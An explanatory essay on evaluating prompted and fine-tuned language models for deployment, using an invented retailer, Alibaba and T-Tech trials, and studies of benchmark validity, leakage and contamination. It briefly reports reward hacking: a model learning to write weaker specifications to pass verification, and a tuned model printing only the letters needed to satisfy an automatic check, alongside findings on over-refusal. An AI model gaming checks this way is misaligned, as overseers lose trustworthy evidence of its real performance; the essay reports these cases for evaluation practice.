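# Evaluating fine-tuned and prompted language models for deployment: methods and their validity

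## What is tested, and what a test can show

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each word is. The same model can summarise a contract, write code or answer a complaint, but it rarely follows the exact rules of the organisation using it. So the organisation adapts the model and then evaluates it, which means gathering evidence to decide whether the adapted model is fit for use.

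### Adapting a model

Prompting adapts a model without changing its weights. A team writes instructions, often with worked examples and reference documents, and the software sends them to the model with each request. Fine-tuning changes the weights, usually by training the model further on requests the team has collected and paired with good answers, so that similar answers become more probable. Some teams instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

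Someone can change a prompted model in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions, while fine-tuning requires data and a training run. But fine-tuning can teach a model behavior that is hard to describe in a prompt, and a small fine-tuned model may do one job as well as a much larger general one, faster and for less money.

A fine-tuned model still runs with a prompt, and its answers depend on both the weights and the prompt. They also depend on the documents the model looks up. If a shop's model checks the returns policy before it answers, editing the policy page changes the answers even though the model stays the same. Other factors are the tools the model can call, what the system remembers from earlier conversations, numerical precision (operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory) and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each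 word. Together with the model version and the prompt, these make up the configuration. A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested, so once any part changes, the old score no longer describes the system in use.

Sometimes the supplier makes the change. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page commits the company to at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. A fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. The company is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A company that wants to begin fine-tuning must now find another supplier or tune a model whose weights are public.

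### A retailer with two candidates

For example, an online retailer might want a language model to draft replies for its customer-support staff. It has two candidates. One is a large general model, rented from a supplier, with a long prompt that contains the retailer's policies. The other is a smaller model that the retailer has fine-tuned on several years of its staff's replies. Either way, a member of staff reads each draft and sends it, edits it or throws it away.

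A specification is the set of written, checkable requirements that a system must meet. The retailer's specification requires every reply to be correct under company policy, but the retailer wants the system so that customers' problems are solved without a second contact. Support departments call this aim first contact resolution. Fin's *Resolution Rate*, a vendor's glossary entry, defines it as the percentage of issues resolved in the first interaction with no follow-up.

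The retailer is invented, but Intercom, a customer-service software company, faced a similar choice. It used to run the main answering model of its support agent, Fin, on general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 it switched to Apex 1.0, a small model it had trained for customer service. According to the company's own figures in VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Apex resolved 73.1% of customer issues, against 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. "Resolved" here means fully resolved without a human stepping in. The retailer needs a slightly different measure, because all its replies pass through a human and it cares about whether the customer has to come back.

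### Meeting the specification and serving the purpose

A customer writes that a parcel is nine days late, and the retailer's policy allows a refund once a parcel is fourteen days late. One draft reply apologises, explains the rule correctly and invites the customer to write again in five days. Another explains the same rule, adds that staff have opened a search with the carrier, and promises an automatic refund on day fourteen. A reviewer who checks drafts against the policy will give both full marks, even though the first makes a second contact almost certain.

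Engineers use "verification" for checking a system against its specification and "validation" for checking it against its purpose. *claimcheck* (2026), a paper on whether formal specifications express what people meant, takes the distinction from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 described verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. An automatic verifier does only verification. Training can also widen the gap between specification and purpose. If a model earns rewards for code that passes verification, it can learn to write weaker specifications. *claimcheck* describes how the designers of an earlier system, AlphaVerus, guarded against this by having it look for a trivial program that would also pass, a sign that the specification is too weak.

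Validation cannot replace verification, though, so the retailer needs evidence from both. A draft that grants the refund on day nine would please the customer and prevent a second contact, but it would break the policy.

Standards bodies tie validation to a particular use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, adopts an international definition of validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils the "requirements for a specific intended use or application". A model therefore cannot be validated in general. Even if a configuration has been shown to draft good replies for a furniture shop, a bank needs new evidence before relying on it. The definition does not specify the requirements, so someone has to write them. If the retailer's only written requirement is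 that replies be correct under its policy, a team can satisfy the wording of the standard without checking whether customers write back.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability concerns the system's behaviour. NIST again borrows a general engineering definition, the ability to perform "as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. For language models, the useful sense is how consistently a system gives acceptable results across repeated runs, reworded inputs and changed conditions. If the retailer sends the late-parcel message ten times and gets eight correct drafts and two containing an invented thirty-day rule, the system has a reliability problem that the retailer would probably have missed with a single run.

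Validity concerns what people conclude from a score. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality it is said to measure, and predictive validity is the degree to which it predicts a later outcome, such as success in use. Suppose the retailer scores drafts by counting apologies and friendly phrases. Repeating the count would give the same result, and a model could score high every time, but the retailer would learn almost nothing about whether the drafts solve customers' problems. Public benchmarks raise the same doubt, because their questions may have little in common with those in a support queue.

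A good average score does not show whether the system will do as well on the next run, or whether the score is relevant to the system's purpose.

### Offline tests and live trials

An offline test uses stored or simulated cases and affects no real user. The retailer could take a thousand old customer messages, have both candidates draft replies and let experienced staff grade them. This is cheap, and the team can repeat it after every change to the prompt. It shows what each model would have written but not what the customer would have done next, because the customer in the stored case was responding to a different reply.

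A live trial tests the system with real users. An A/B test is a live trial that randomly assigns each user to the old version or the new one. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, describes the usual setup. Each user keeps the same version across visits, the software logs what users do, and the team computes its measures for each group and compares them. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance in everything except the version they received. If the difference in outcomes is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the new version is the likely cause.

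In early 2024, Alibaba ran a trial close to the retailer's case on its shopping platform Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 human support agents, all with less than a year in the job. About half, picked at random, received an assistant that combined Alibaba's Qwen language models with algorithms fine-tuned for support chats. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the agent could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. The other half worked without the assistant. The trial therefore compared an assistant with no assistant, not two models.

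Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days (38% across the data) did not measurably change.

These numbers also show why the control group was useful. Among agents with the assistant, the average rating rose from 3.16 in the four weeks before the trial to 3.27 during it. Without a control group, a company would have credited the whole 0.11 gain to the software, but the randomised estimate is well under half that. The two calculations average over agents somewhat differently, but most of these agents had started only four or five months earlier and were presumably improving anyway. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that a gaming company's resolution rate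 rose from 68% to 75% overnight when Apex took over. An overnight jump is harder to attribute to gradual learning, but this is still a before-and-after comparison at one customer, chosen by the vendor.

Alibaba's assistant gave customers quicker and more pleasant conversations, but they contacted customer service again just as often. Had Alibaba measured success by ratings alone, it would have seen only the improvement. In a second trial at Alibaba, in August 2024, an AI agent answered some standardised chats by itself while a human worker supervised. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that chats open to the AI agent were shorter and received substantially lower ratings, again with little change in repeat contacts. Ratings rose in the first trial and fell in the second, but in neither trial did they give much indication of whether customers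 would contact customer service again.

Repeat contact is also an imperfect measure, because customers who give up do not write back, and some problems recur for reasons unrelated to the reply. Ratings are limited in a different way, because customers rated only about 15% of the chats in the first trial. For a retailer with this aim, I would trust repeat contacts more than ratings, but I would also want to read some transcripts.

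In the first trial, agents used the assistant's suggestions, edited or not, in about a fifth of chats, and 17.9% of those who had the assistant never used it. Acceptance means the agents' decision to use the output, which grading stored drafts would not have revealed. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions had about four times the effect of merely having them available.

### How teams evaluate the systems they run

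Few companies publish trials like Alibaba's. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives the best picture of ordinary practice. It covers agents, which are systems where a language model carries out a task in several steps using tools. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or in a pilot.

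Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams (70%) used off-the-shelf models with prompts and no weight tuning. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for selected clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams said they preferred prompting partly because a tuned model needs costly retraining whenever its base model changes. But prompts and tests also come to depend on the quirks of one model version, and one team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break its workflows. However, three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had tuned their models, including one building a tool for customer-care staff. The retailer's smaller candidate is therefore less unusual than it would seem from the 70% figure alone.

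On evaluation, 74% of respondents reported that experts, operators or end users check outputs for correctness. About half (52%) used judge models (language models that score another model's outputs), and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues summarise this by saying that agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, which is a little stronger than the question supports. Respondents could tick several methods, so the 74% includes every team that used human checking, whether or not it was their main method. Only 31 people answered the question, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The interviews support the general picture, since every team that used a judge model also used human review. In some teams, the judge gave each response a confidence score, experts reviewed the responses with low scores, and staff checked a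 random sample of the rest.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set of their own (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the running system. Of the other five, four had built theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one had started from scratch with expert labels. Teams in regulated fields said that no public data existed and that collecting and labelling their own took months. A company selling communication services said that each client had its own tools and local way of speaking, so a test set for one client was of little use for the next. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with a non-agentic baseline, such as existing software or people doing the work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed.

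Correctness was often hard to test. It is easiest to test in programming, where compiling the code and running its tests gives an answer within minutes. A team automating insurance work learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals, long after the agent had produced its output. The retailer can check a draft against policy on the same day, but has to wait several days to learn whether the customer wrote again.

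How far these figures generalise depends on who took part. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional networks, then reached others, partly through talks at events about agents. They circulated the survey at a Berkeley summit and an industry meetup, in an online course on agents, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

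The main results cover only deployed systems, not prototypes or retired ones, so they cannot show that human checking or simple prompting got those systems into production. Teams whose agents failed may have worked in much the same way.

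## From the intended use to a specification and a test set

Before testing anything, the retailer should write down the decision that the test has to inform. It must choose between the prompted model, the fine-tuned model and continuing without drafts. A useful question is whether drafts from either model would let staff solve more problems at the first contact without breaking company policy more often than they do now. This is more useful than asking which model is better at customer service, which does not settle the choice.

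GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* gives a worked example. GitHub scans the code it hosts for passwords and keys that developers have left there by mistake. Many of the alerts are false, so the company wanted a language model to filter them. Its team asked whether the system could cut false alerts and still catch enough real credentials to be safe, rather than whether the model could classify strings correctly.

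The next step is to list the people the system affects and how each kind of error harms them. At GitHub, a false alert wastes a developer's time, but suppressing an alert for a real credential can do much more harm. At the retailer, a clumsy draft takes a member of staff a minute to edit. An invented refund rule costs money if someone in a hurry sends it. A draft that tells a customer to keep using a heater that smells of burning could do far more harm than either. The retailer needs a rough idea, though not an exact figure, of how many clumsy drafts it would accept to avoid one dangerous one.

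### Writing requirements that someone can check

A requirement is checkable if two people reading the same draft would usually agree on whether the draft meets it. For example, "If a parcel is late, give the date from which the customer can claim a refund" is checkable, unlike "Be helpful."

Teams rarely think of every requirement in advance. *Eval-driven development* (Girme, Miller and colleagues) describes how Airbnb's engineers start by running about 100 examples through a prototype, reading every output and sorting the mistakes. The engineers also name one person to decide when colleagues disagree about what counts as correct. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming about possible failures and from errors in real outputs. They kept 60 in total across three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice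 and describing products.

They then tested what happens when a prompt leaves some requirements out. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for formatting rules but 22.9% for rules that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. When the model version changed, performance on 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones.

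Putting every requirement in the prompt can make models follow them less reliably. Models followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the prompt at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. The prompt need not include every requirement in the specification, but the team should still test them all, including those it left out because the model already meets them.

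### One main measure and several guardrails

A long list of requirements isn't enough to choose a candidate, because each candidate may do best on at least one of them. GitHub sorted its measures into three levels. The main aim was to reduce false alerts. Recall, the share of real credentials that the system still flags, was a safety constraint, and a new version could advance only if any loss of recall stayed within a range fixed beforehand. Response time, cost, reliability and compatibility with existing software were operational guardrails. A version that cut false alerts modestly and stayed within the limits could therefore go on to further testing, while one that cut them much more but lost too much recall could not.

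GitHub reduced false alerts by 95% on its offline dataset while keeping recall within the permitted range. The company does not publish that range, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it was. GitHub treated the result only as grounds for an online experiment.

The retailer's main offline measure could be the share of drafts that experienced staff judge correct and complete enough to prevent a second message. Its guardrails could be policy breaches, unsafe advice, waiting time and cost per draft. It should set limits for these guardrails before anyone sees a score, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose limits that its preferred candidate meets.

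### Drawing the cases

Real user requests are usually the best source of test cases. The retailer could randomly sample three months of customer messages, including a sale period. The sample would have roughly the right mix of requests, but a set of 300 messages might contain only a few about dangerous products.

Stratified sampling solves this. The team divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. It can then take extra cases from a rare, high-stakes stratum, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates an overall score. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows how much the correction matters. It checked 3,000 passages translated from Pali into English, deliberately including the 500 that looked riskiest. A panel of language models found major errors in 28.0% of those 500 and in about 2.7% of the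 other 2,500. The sample's uncorrected rate of 6.9% is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in the full collection.

How cases are assigned to strata can also distort the test set. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a bank of 1,000 logged sessions, half of them about coding, although coding makes up most of the real traffic. A session entered a stratum only if a judge model confirmed that it belonged there. The paper acknowledges that this probably excluded ambiguous sessions and made the accuracy figures too high. The retailer should keep messages that fit two categories or none in its test set.

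Teams should also be careful when they use stored outcomes as correct answers. Developers close GitHub alerts because the alert was wrong, but also because they have replaced the credential, accepted the risk or need to get on with their work. Similarly, a closed ticket at the retailer does not mean the reply was right. Staff should check the answers for important and ambiguous cases by hand. Invented cases can fill gaps, such as a product fault that nobody has reported yet, but they do not show how often such messages arrive.

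### Weighting the score back to the traffic

Suppose the retailer draws 100 messages from each of three strata and records the share of acceptable drafts. The figures are invented to show how the calculation works. With 100 cases per stratum, chance alone could move each share by several percentage points.

| Request type | Share of traffic | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
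| Delivery | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| Returns and refunds | 25% | 82% | 80% |
| Faulty or dangerous goods | 5% | 80% | 50% |
| **Plain average** | | **82.0%** | **74.0%** |
| **Traffic-weighted average** | | **83.3%** | **86.9%** |

The plain average counts each stratum equally and puts the prompted model ahead by eight points. The weighted average multiplies each stratum's score by its share of traffic and adds the results. For the fine-tuned model that is 0.70 × 92 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 86.9, which puts it ahead by 3.6 points. As *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) notes, public benchmarks typically use the plain average, which assumes that every question matters equally.

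The weighted average estimates how often staff would get an acceptable draft, but it treats all failures as equally bad. In 10,000 messages, the fine-tuned model would produce 1,060 bad drafts in the first two strata and 250 in the third, compared with 1,570 and 100 for the prompted model. If a bad draft about a dangerous product is more than 3.4 times as bad as an ordinary one, the prompted model is the better choice. A guardrail on the third stratum would lead to the same decision without requiring anyone to estimate that ratio. The retailer could also use the fine-tuned model for delivery questions only.

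### Keeping test cases out of the training data

The retailer's fine-tuned model is trained and tested on old messages. If some messages appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by reproducing answers it has seen. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tested this by adding increasing portions of the test set to a model's training data, and the model's score rose almost linearly.

Shuffling the messages and setting some aside does not prevent the problem. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) tests models that assign product codes to short descriptions, using 1.26 million purchase records from California and Washington State. Government offices buy the same things repeatedly, so after a random split, about 61% of the test records in each state had a description that also appeared in the training data. On the Californian records, the best simple model scored 56.0%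 on repeated descriptions and 31.9% on new ones.

Leakage can also hide which model is better. On the Washington records, a method that copies the code of the most similar training example scored 87.5%, against 87.1% for a small fine-tuned language model. When Gupta put all records with the same description on one side of the split, the copying method fell to 79.5% and the language model only to 83.0%. Leakage had raised the first score by 8.0 points and the second by 4.1, so subtracting a standard amount from both would not have corrected the comparison.

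The remedy is to split by whatever the cases have in common, so the retailer would keep all messages from one customer, or about one order, on the same side. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) recommends the same for clinical notes, where two test pairs from one consultation share a transcript. In *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026), fine-tuned models turned requests about drug discovery into sequences of software steps. Once the researchers kept all rewordings of a task on the same side of the split, the models produced exactly the right sequence only 45% to 55% of the time. A team can also train on earlier months and test on later ones, which is closer to what happens after release.

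A reworded message may have the same content as the original, so removing identical text is not enough. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that reworded duplicates get past the usual filters and can raise scores about as much as exact copies. But customers do ask the same questions, so a test set without familiar ones would be harder than the job. The retailer should remove copies and rewordings of the same case, keep common questions from new customers, and report separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar requests.

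Gupta compared the estimate for new descriptions with live use. In a commercial product, the model handled only purchases that earlier records could not settle, and reviewers accepted 351 of its 1,084 suggestions (32.4%), very close to the 31.9% from the Californian data. However, Gupta founded the company that makes the product, acceptance rates at the three customers ranged over about nine percentage points, and the reviewed suggestions were not a random sample. The match is encouraging evidence of predictive validity, but it may be partly luck.

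The team should freeze the test set before training or prompt tuning begins, since prompts can overfit a test set too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, prompt changes that gained five to seven points on 20 consultations brought no detectable gain on 47 others. The retailer therefore needs a development set that it can use freely and a separate final set that it does not use during development. The final set will eventually go out of date. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which studies an agent in commercial use, advises recalibrating a fixed test subset after material changes to the model, prompt or tools, or when results shift for a sustained period.

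### A corporate platform that trained against its own traffic

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe these steps on a much larger scale. Their company, T-Tech, runs language models on its own machines for more than 200 internal applications, mostly in Russian. Each team had picked its own model, and the growing number of models was using up the available processors. T-Tech wanted one model that could replace many of the existing ones. Most applications had too little traffic for a reliable A/B test, so T-Tech had to rely on offline tests more than usual in making the decision.

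Three people first sorted 2,500 responses by their main fault. Failures to follow instructions, including formatting rules, made up 37.9%, and wrong classifications made up 36.0%. In a separate review of requests that involved tools, about 12% of traffic, the models usually picked the right tool but filled in its Russian-language details badly.

To build a general benchmark, they drew from about 100,000 requests a month. Many requests shared a template and differed only in an inserted name or number, so a random sample was full of near-duplicates. Always picking the most unusual remaining request gave variety but badly distorted the mix of applications. They instead masked the changing parts, grouped requests by template, and drew varied examples from each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests then gets ten times as many test cases as one with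 100, instead of a hundred times.

This kept the mix of task types close to production, but the mix of applications was noticeably further from production than under random sampling. A plain average over such a set also gives the most common templates less weight than they have in the traffic. In return, T-Tech got better coverage of small applications, a tradeoff that seems reasonable for a model that must serve every application.

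Three further benchmarks covered instructions, tool calls and searches of internal documents. In the instruction benchmark, only about a third of the sampled requests remained after automatic checks were written and validated. In the tool-call benchmark, the researchers dropped about 28% of examples because experts could not agree on a stable set of acceptable answers or because the answer was entirely free text. The instruction and tool-call benchmarks both began with real traffic but cover only the part of it that a program can score.

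The team based the training on these faults. They used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, one each for general requests, instructions and tools, and then merged the versions' weights. They also used the benchmarks to make smaller choices, such as the order of merging. Automatic checks alone were a poor training target. One model, told to write an answer whose lines began with the letters of a given word, printed only the letters. The team added a penalty for low-quality replies that passed the check.

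| In-house benchmark | Original Qwen3-32B | Tuned model | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General requests | 59.5 | 69.6 | 65.8 |
| Following instructions | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Calling tools | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Searching internal documents | 0.478 | 0.557 | 0.669 |

The tuned model beat one about seven times its size on three of the four. Tsymboi and colleagues kept the test items, and other requests from the same templates, out of the training data. But they used the general benchmark while making design choices, so the final score on it is probably slightly too high. Two public tool-use tests give better evidence, because they were not used to choose the tool-calling version. In separate experiments, the tool-calling training raised the scores on these tests from 54.6 to 73.0 and from 31.5 to 38.2.

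Six months after its introduction, the merged model handled 116 million requests a month, half of the platform's traffic, at roughly a third of the larger model's cost per word processed. Few teams went back to their old model, and those that did needed stronger agents for complex work. This is good evidence that teams accepted the merged model, although its low cost and the company's wish to consolidate may have kept some of them using it. The paper reports no live comparison of outcomes, so this evidence does not show that employees' work improved.

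### When the evidence is enough for a decision

A test set can match the traffic perfectly and still fail to measure something the decision depends on. The two replies about the late parcel would get the same policy score, although one was far more likely to bring the customer back. If two models differ in the same way, the retailer should release the one more likely to bring customers back and reject the other, but it cannot identify that model from the policy score.

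Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this into a general condition. Evidence suffices for a decision only if no two candidates with the same evidence need different decisions. In symbols, S is the set of possible candidates, E(s) is the evidence about candidate s, and D(s) is the right decision about it. The evidence is complete when, for every s and t in S,

E(s) = E(t) implies D(s) = D(t).

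Candidates with equal evidence always need the same decision exactly when some rule φ turns evidence into the right decision, so that D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate s. If such a rule exists, equal evidence must lead to equal decisions. Conversely, if candidates with equal evidence always need the same decision, the rule can look that decision up. If a test is incomplete, two candidates can have equal evidence but need different decisions. They cannot be distinguished by further calculations on that evidence, which give the same result for both.

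The set S has to include every system that could plausibly have produced the scores. If it contained only the retailer's two models, any difference in their scores would satisfy the condition, and the retailer still would not know which model to release.

In a simulation, Mansouri and Arai represented each candidate as a point in an eight-dimensional space. The benchmark measured three independent directions in that space, and the deployment outcome depended partly on directions it did not measure. They used conformal prediction, which puts a range around each prediction and sets its width from errors on earlier cases, so that about 95% of ranges should contain the true value. In the simulation, 94.98% did for the outcome the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% did for the deployment outcome. When they set the ranges using the deployment outcome itself, coverage returned to 94.42%.

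A bound on the error in predicting the deployment response explains the drop. This error is at most δ + Rg, where δ is the error on the benchmark, g is the size of the part of the deployment response that the benchmark misses, and R is how far candidates can differ in that unmeasured part. A perfect benchmark score makes δ zero but does not change Rg. Error-free measurements settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates when g was at its largest setting.

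The 10.07% depends on a geometry that the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often tests of language models mislead. Their studies of real data cover image recognition, toxicology and materials, but not language models. In the toxicology study, false decisions fell from 1.19% to 0.027%, but the procedure settled only 0.66% of compounds from the existing evidence and sent the rest for the missing laboratory test. For the retailer, the equivalent test would be a live trial that counts repeat contacts.

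The logical condition does carry over, because it makes no assumption about the kind of system. A team can apply it before testing by trying to describe two models with identical scores, one it would release and one it would not. If T-Tech had relied on its general benchmark alone, it would have expected the tuned model to replace the larger one everywhere. The two models scored differently on the document-search benchmark, which involves work that takes several steps, and a few teams returned to their old models because of complex agent work.

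## What public benchmark scores can support

A public benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The retailer can look up scores for dozens of models in an afternoon, while its own test set takes weeks to build, so it makes sense to start with public scores. Suppliers cite these scores to support broad claims, such as that a model is good at reasoning or coding, and the retailer has to decide how much of such a claim to believe.

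### From a score to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the use of a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. The phenomenon is the quality people want to measure, the task is what the model has to do, the metric turns its answers into a number, and the claim is what people conclude from that number. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the correct one. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

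Content validity is one of several kinds of evidence for construct validity. It concerns whether a benchmark's tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon being measured. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore cannot show how well a model handles awkward numbers.

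Convergent validity means that scores on benchmarks of the same phenomenon correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Discriminant validity means that these scores correlate less with scores on benchmarks of other phenomena. If MATH scores correlated just as strongly with scores on geography trivia, they might reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks and be weak evidence of mathematical skill.

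Gupta's comparison of offline accuracy with reviewers' decisions in a live product was a test of predictive validity.

### How often designers check validity

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark designers handle these questions. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

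Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get, was the only method for 12.3% of designers, and another 27.0% used it in part. Only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, which is the most useful comparison for a buyer.

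These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. The review includes papers only through 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### Benchmarks with misleading names

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by concept, and compared the rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks from the analysis, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems.

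Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched one another. The researchers also tried to predict each model's answers to individual questions, first using one ability estimate for both benchmarks in a pair, then a separate estimate for each. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, using separate estimates improved predictions by only 0.011, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. A buyer who sees separate scores for reasoning and knowledge may therefore be seeing two measurements of the same ability.

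BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but accuracy on it can also depend on reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

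Other benchmarks passed the same test. Some measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure over-refusal, which is refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, and describing each model by two abilities instead of one improved predictions by 0.062. Over-refusal benchmarks were designed to measure something that refusal benchmarks missed, and they seem to do so.

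Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with free-text refusal benchmarks. The retailer's drafts are free text, so a multiple-choice test about customer service may be less informative for the retailer than its name suggests.

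Desai and colleagues did not separate general ability from specific skills, and general ability can make benchmarks of different skills look alike. They caution that weak agreement among safety benchmarks does not prove the benchmarks are badly made, because safety may have several distinct parts.

### Contamination and practice at the format

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions or on close equivalents. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for such equivalents. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The best standard filter they tried removed only 6.5% of these equivalents.

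The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had never seen in any form. It did not rise on a separate set of detective puzzles, but these are a poor comparison because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them from the start. Even when reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimate is a natural rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that merely resembled the questions made almost no difference.

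A model can also improve by practicing a type of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a remedy called train-before-test, which gives every model the same practice before comparing them. But training one model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce substantially different scores, so the paper proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set.

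Both problems matter more once a team fine-tunes. Suppose the retailer compares a prompted model with a fine-tuned version of the same model. If the supplier's original training data contained benchmark questions, both scores are too high, and much of the error cancels out in the comparison. If the retailer's own fine-tuning data contains such questions, only the tuned model's score rises, and the whole error looks like a benefit of fine-tuning. This can happen by accident if the team adds a public instruction dataset to its own examples.

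### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Even an uncontaminated benchmark can have faulty questions or scoring. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, then runs hidden tests on the model's proposed fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. Of these, at least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI audited only hard problems, but the faulty problems it found already make up about 16% of the benchmark. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

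OpenAI also found contamination in all three models it probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, the models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Contamination makes faulty tests even more misleading. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that had not memorized it could write a sensible fix and still fail.

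OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken tasks.

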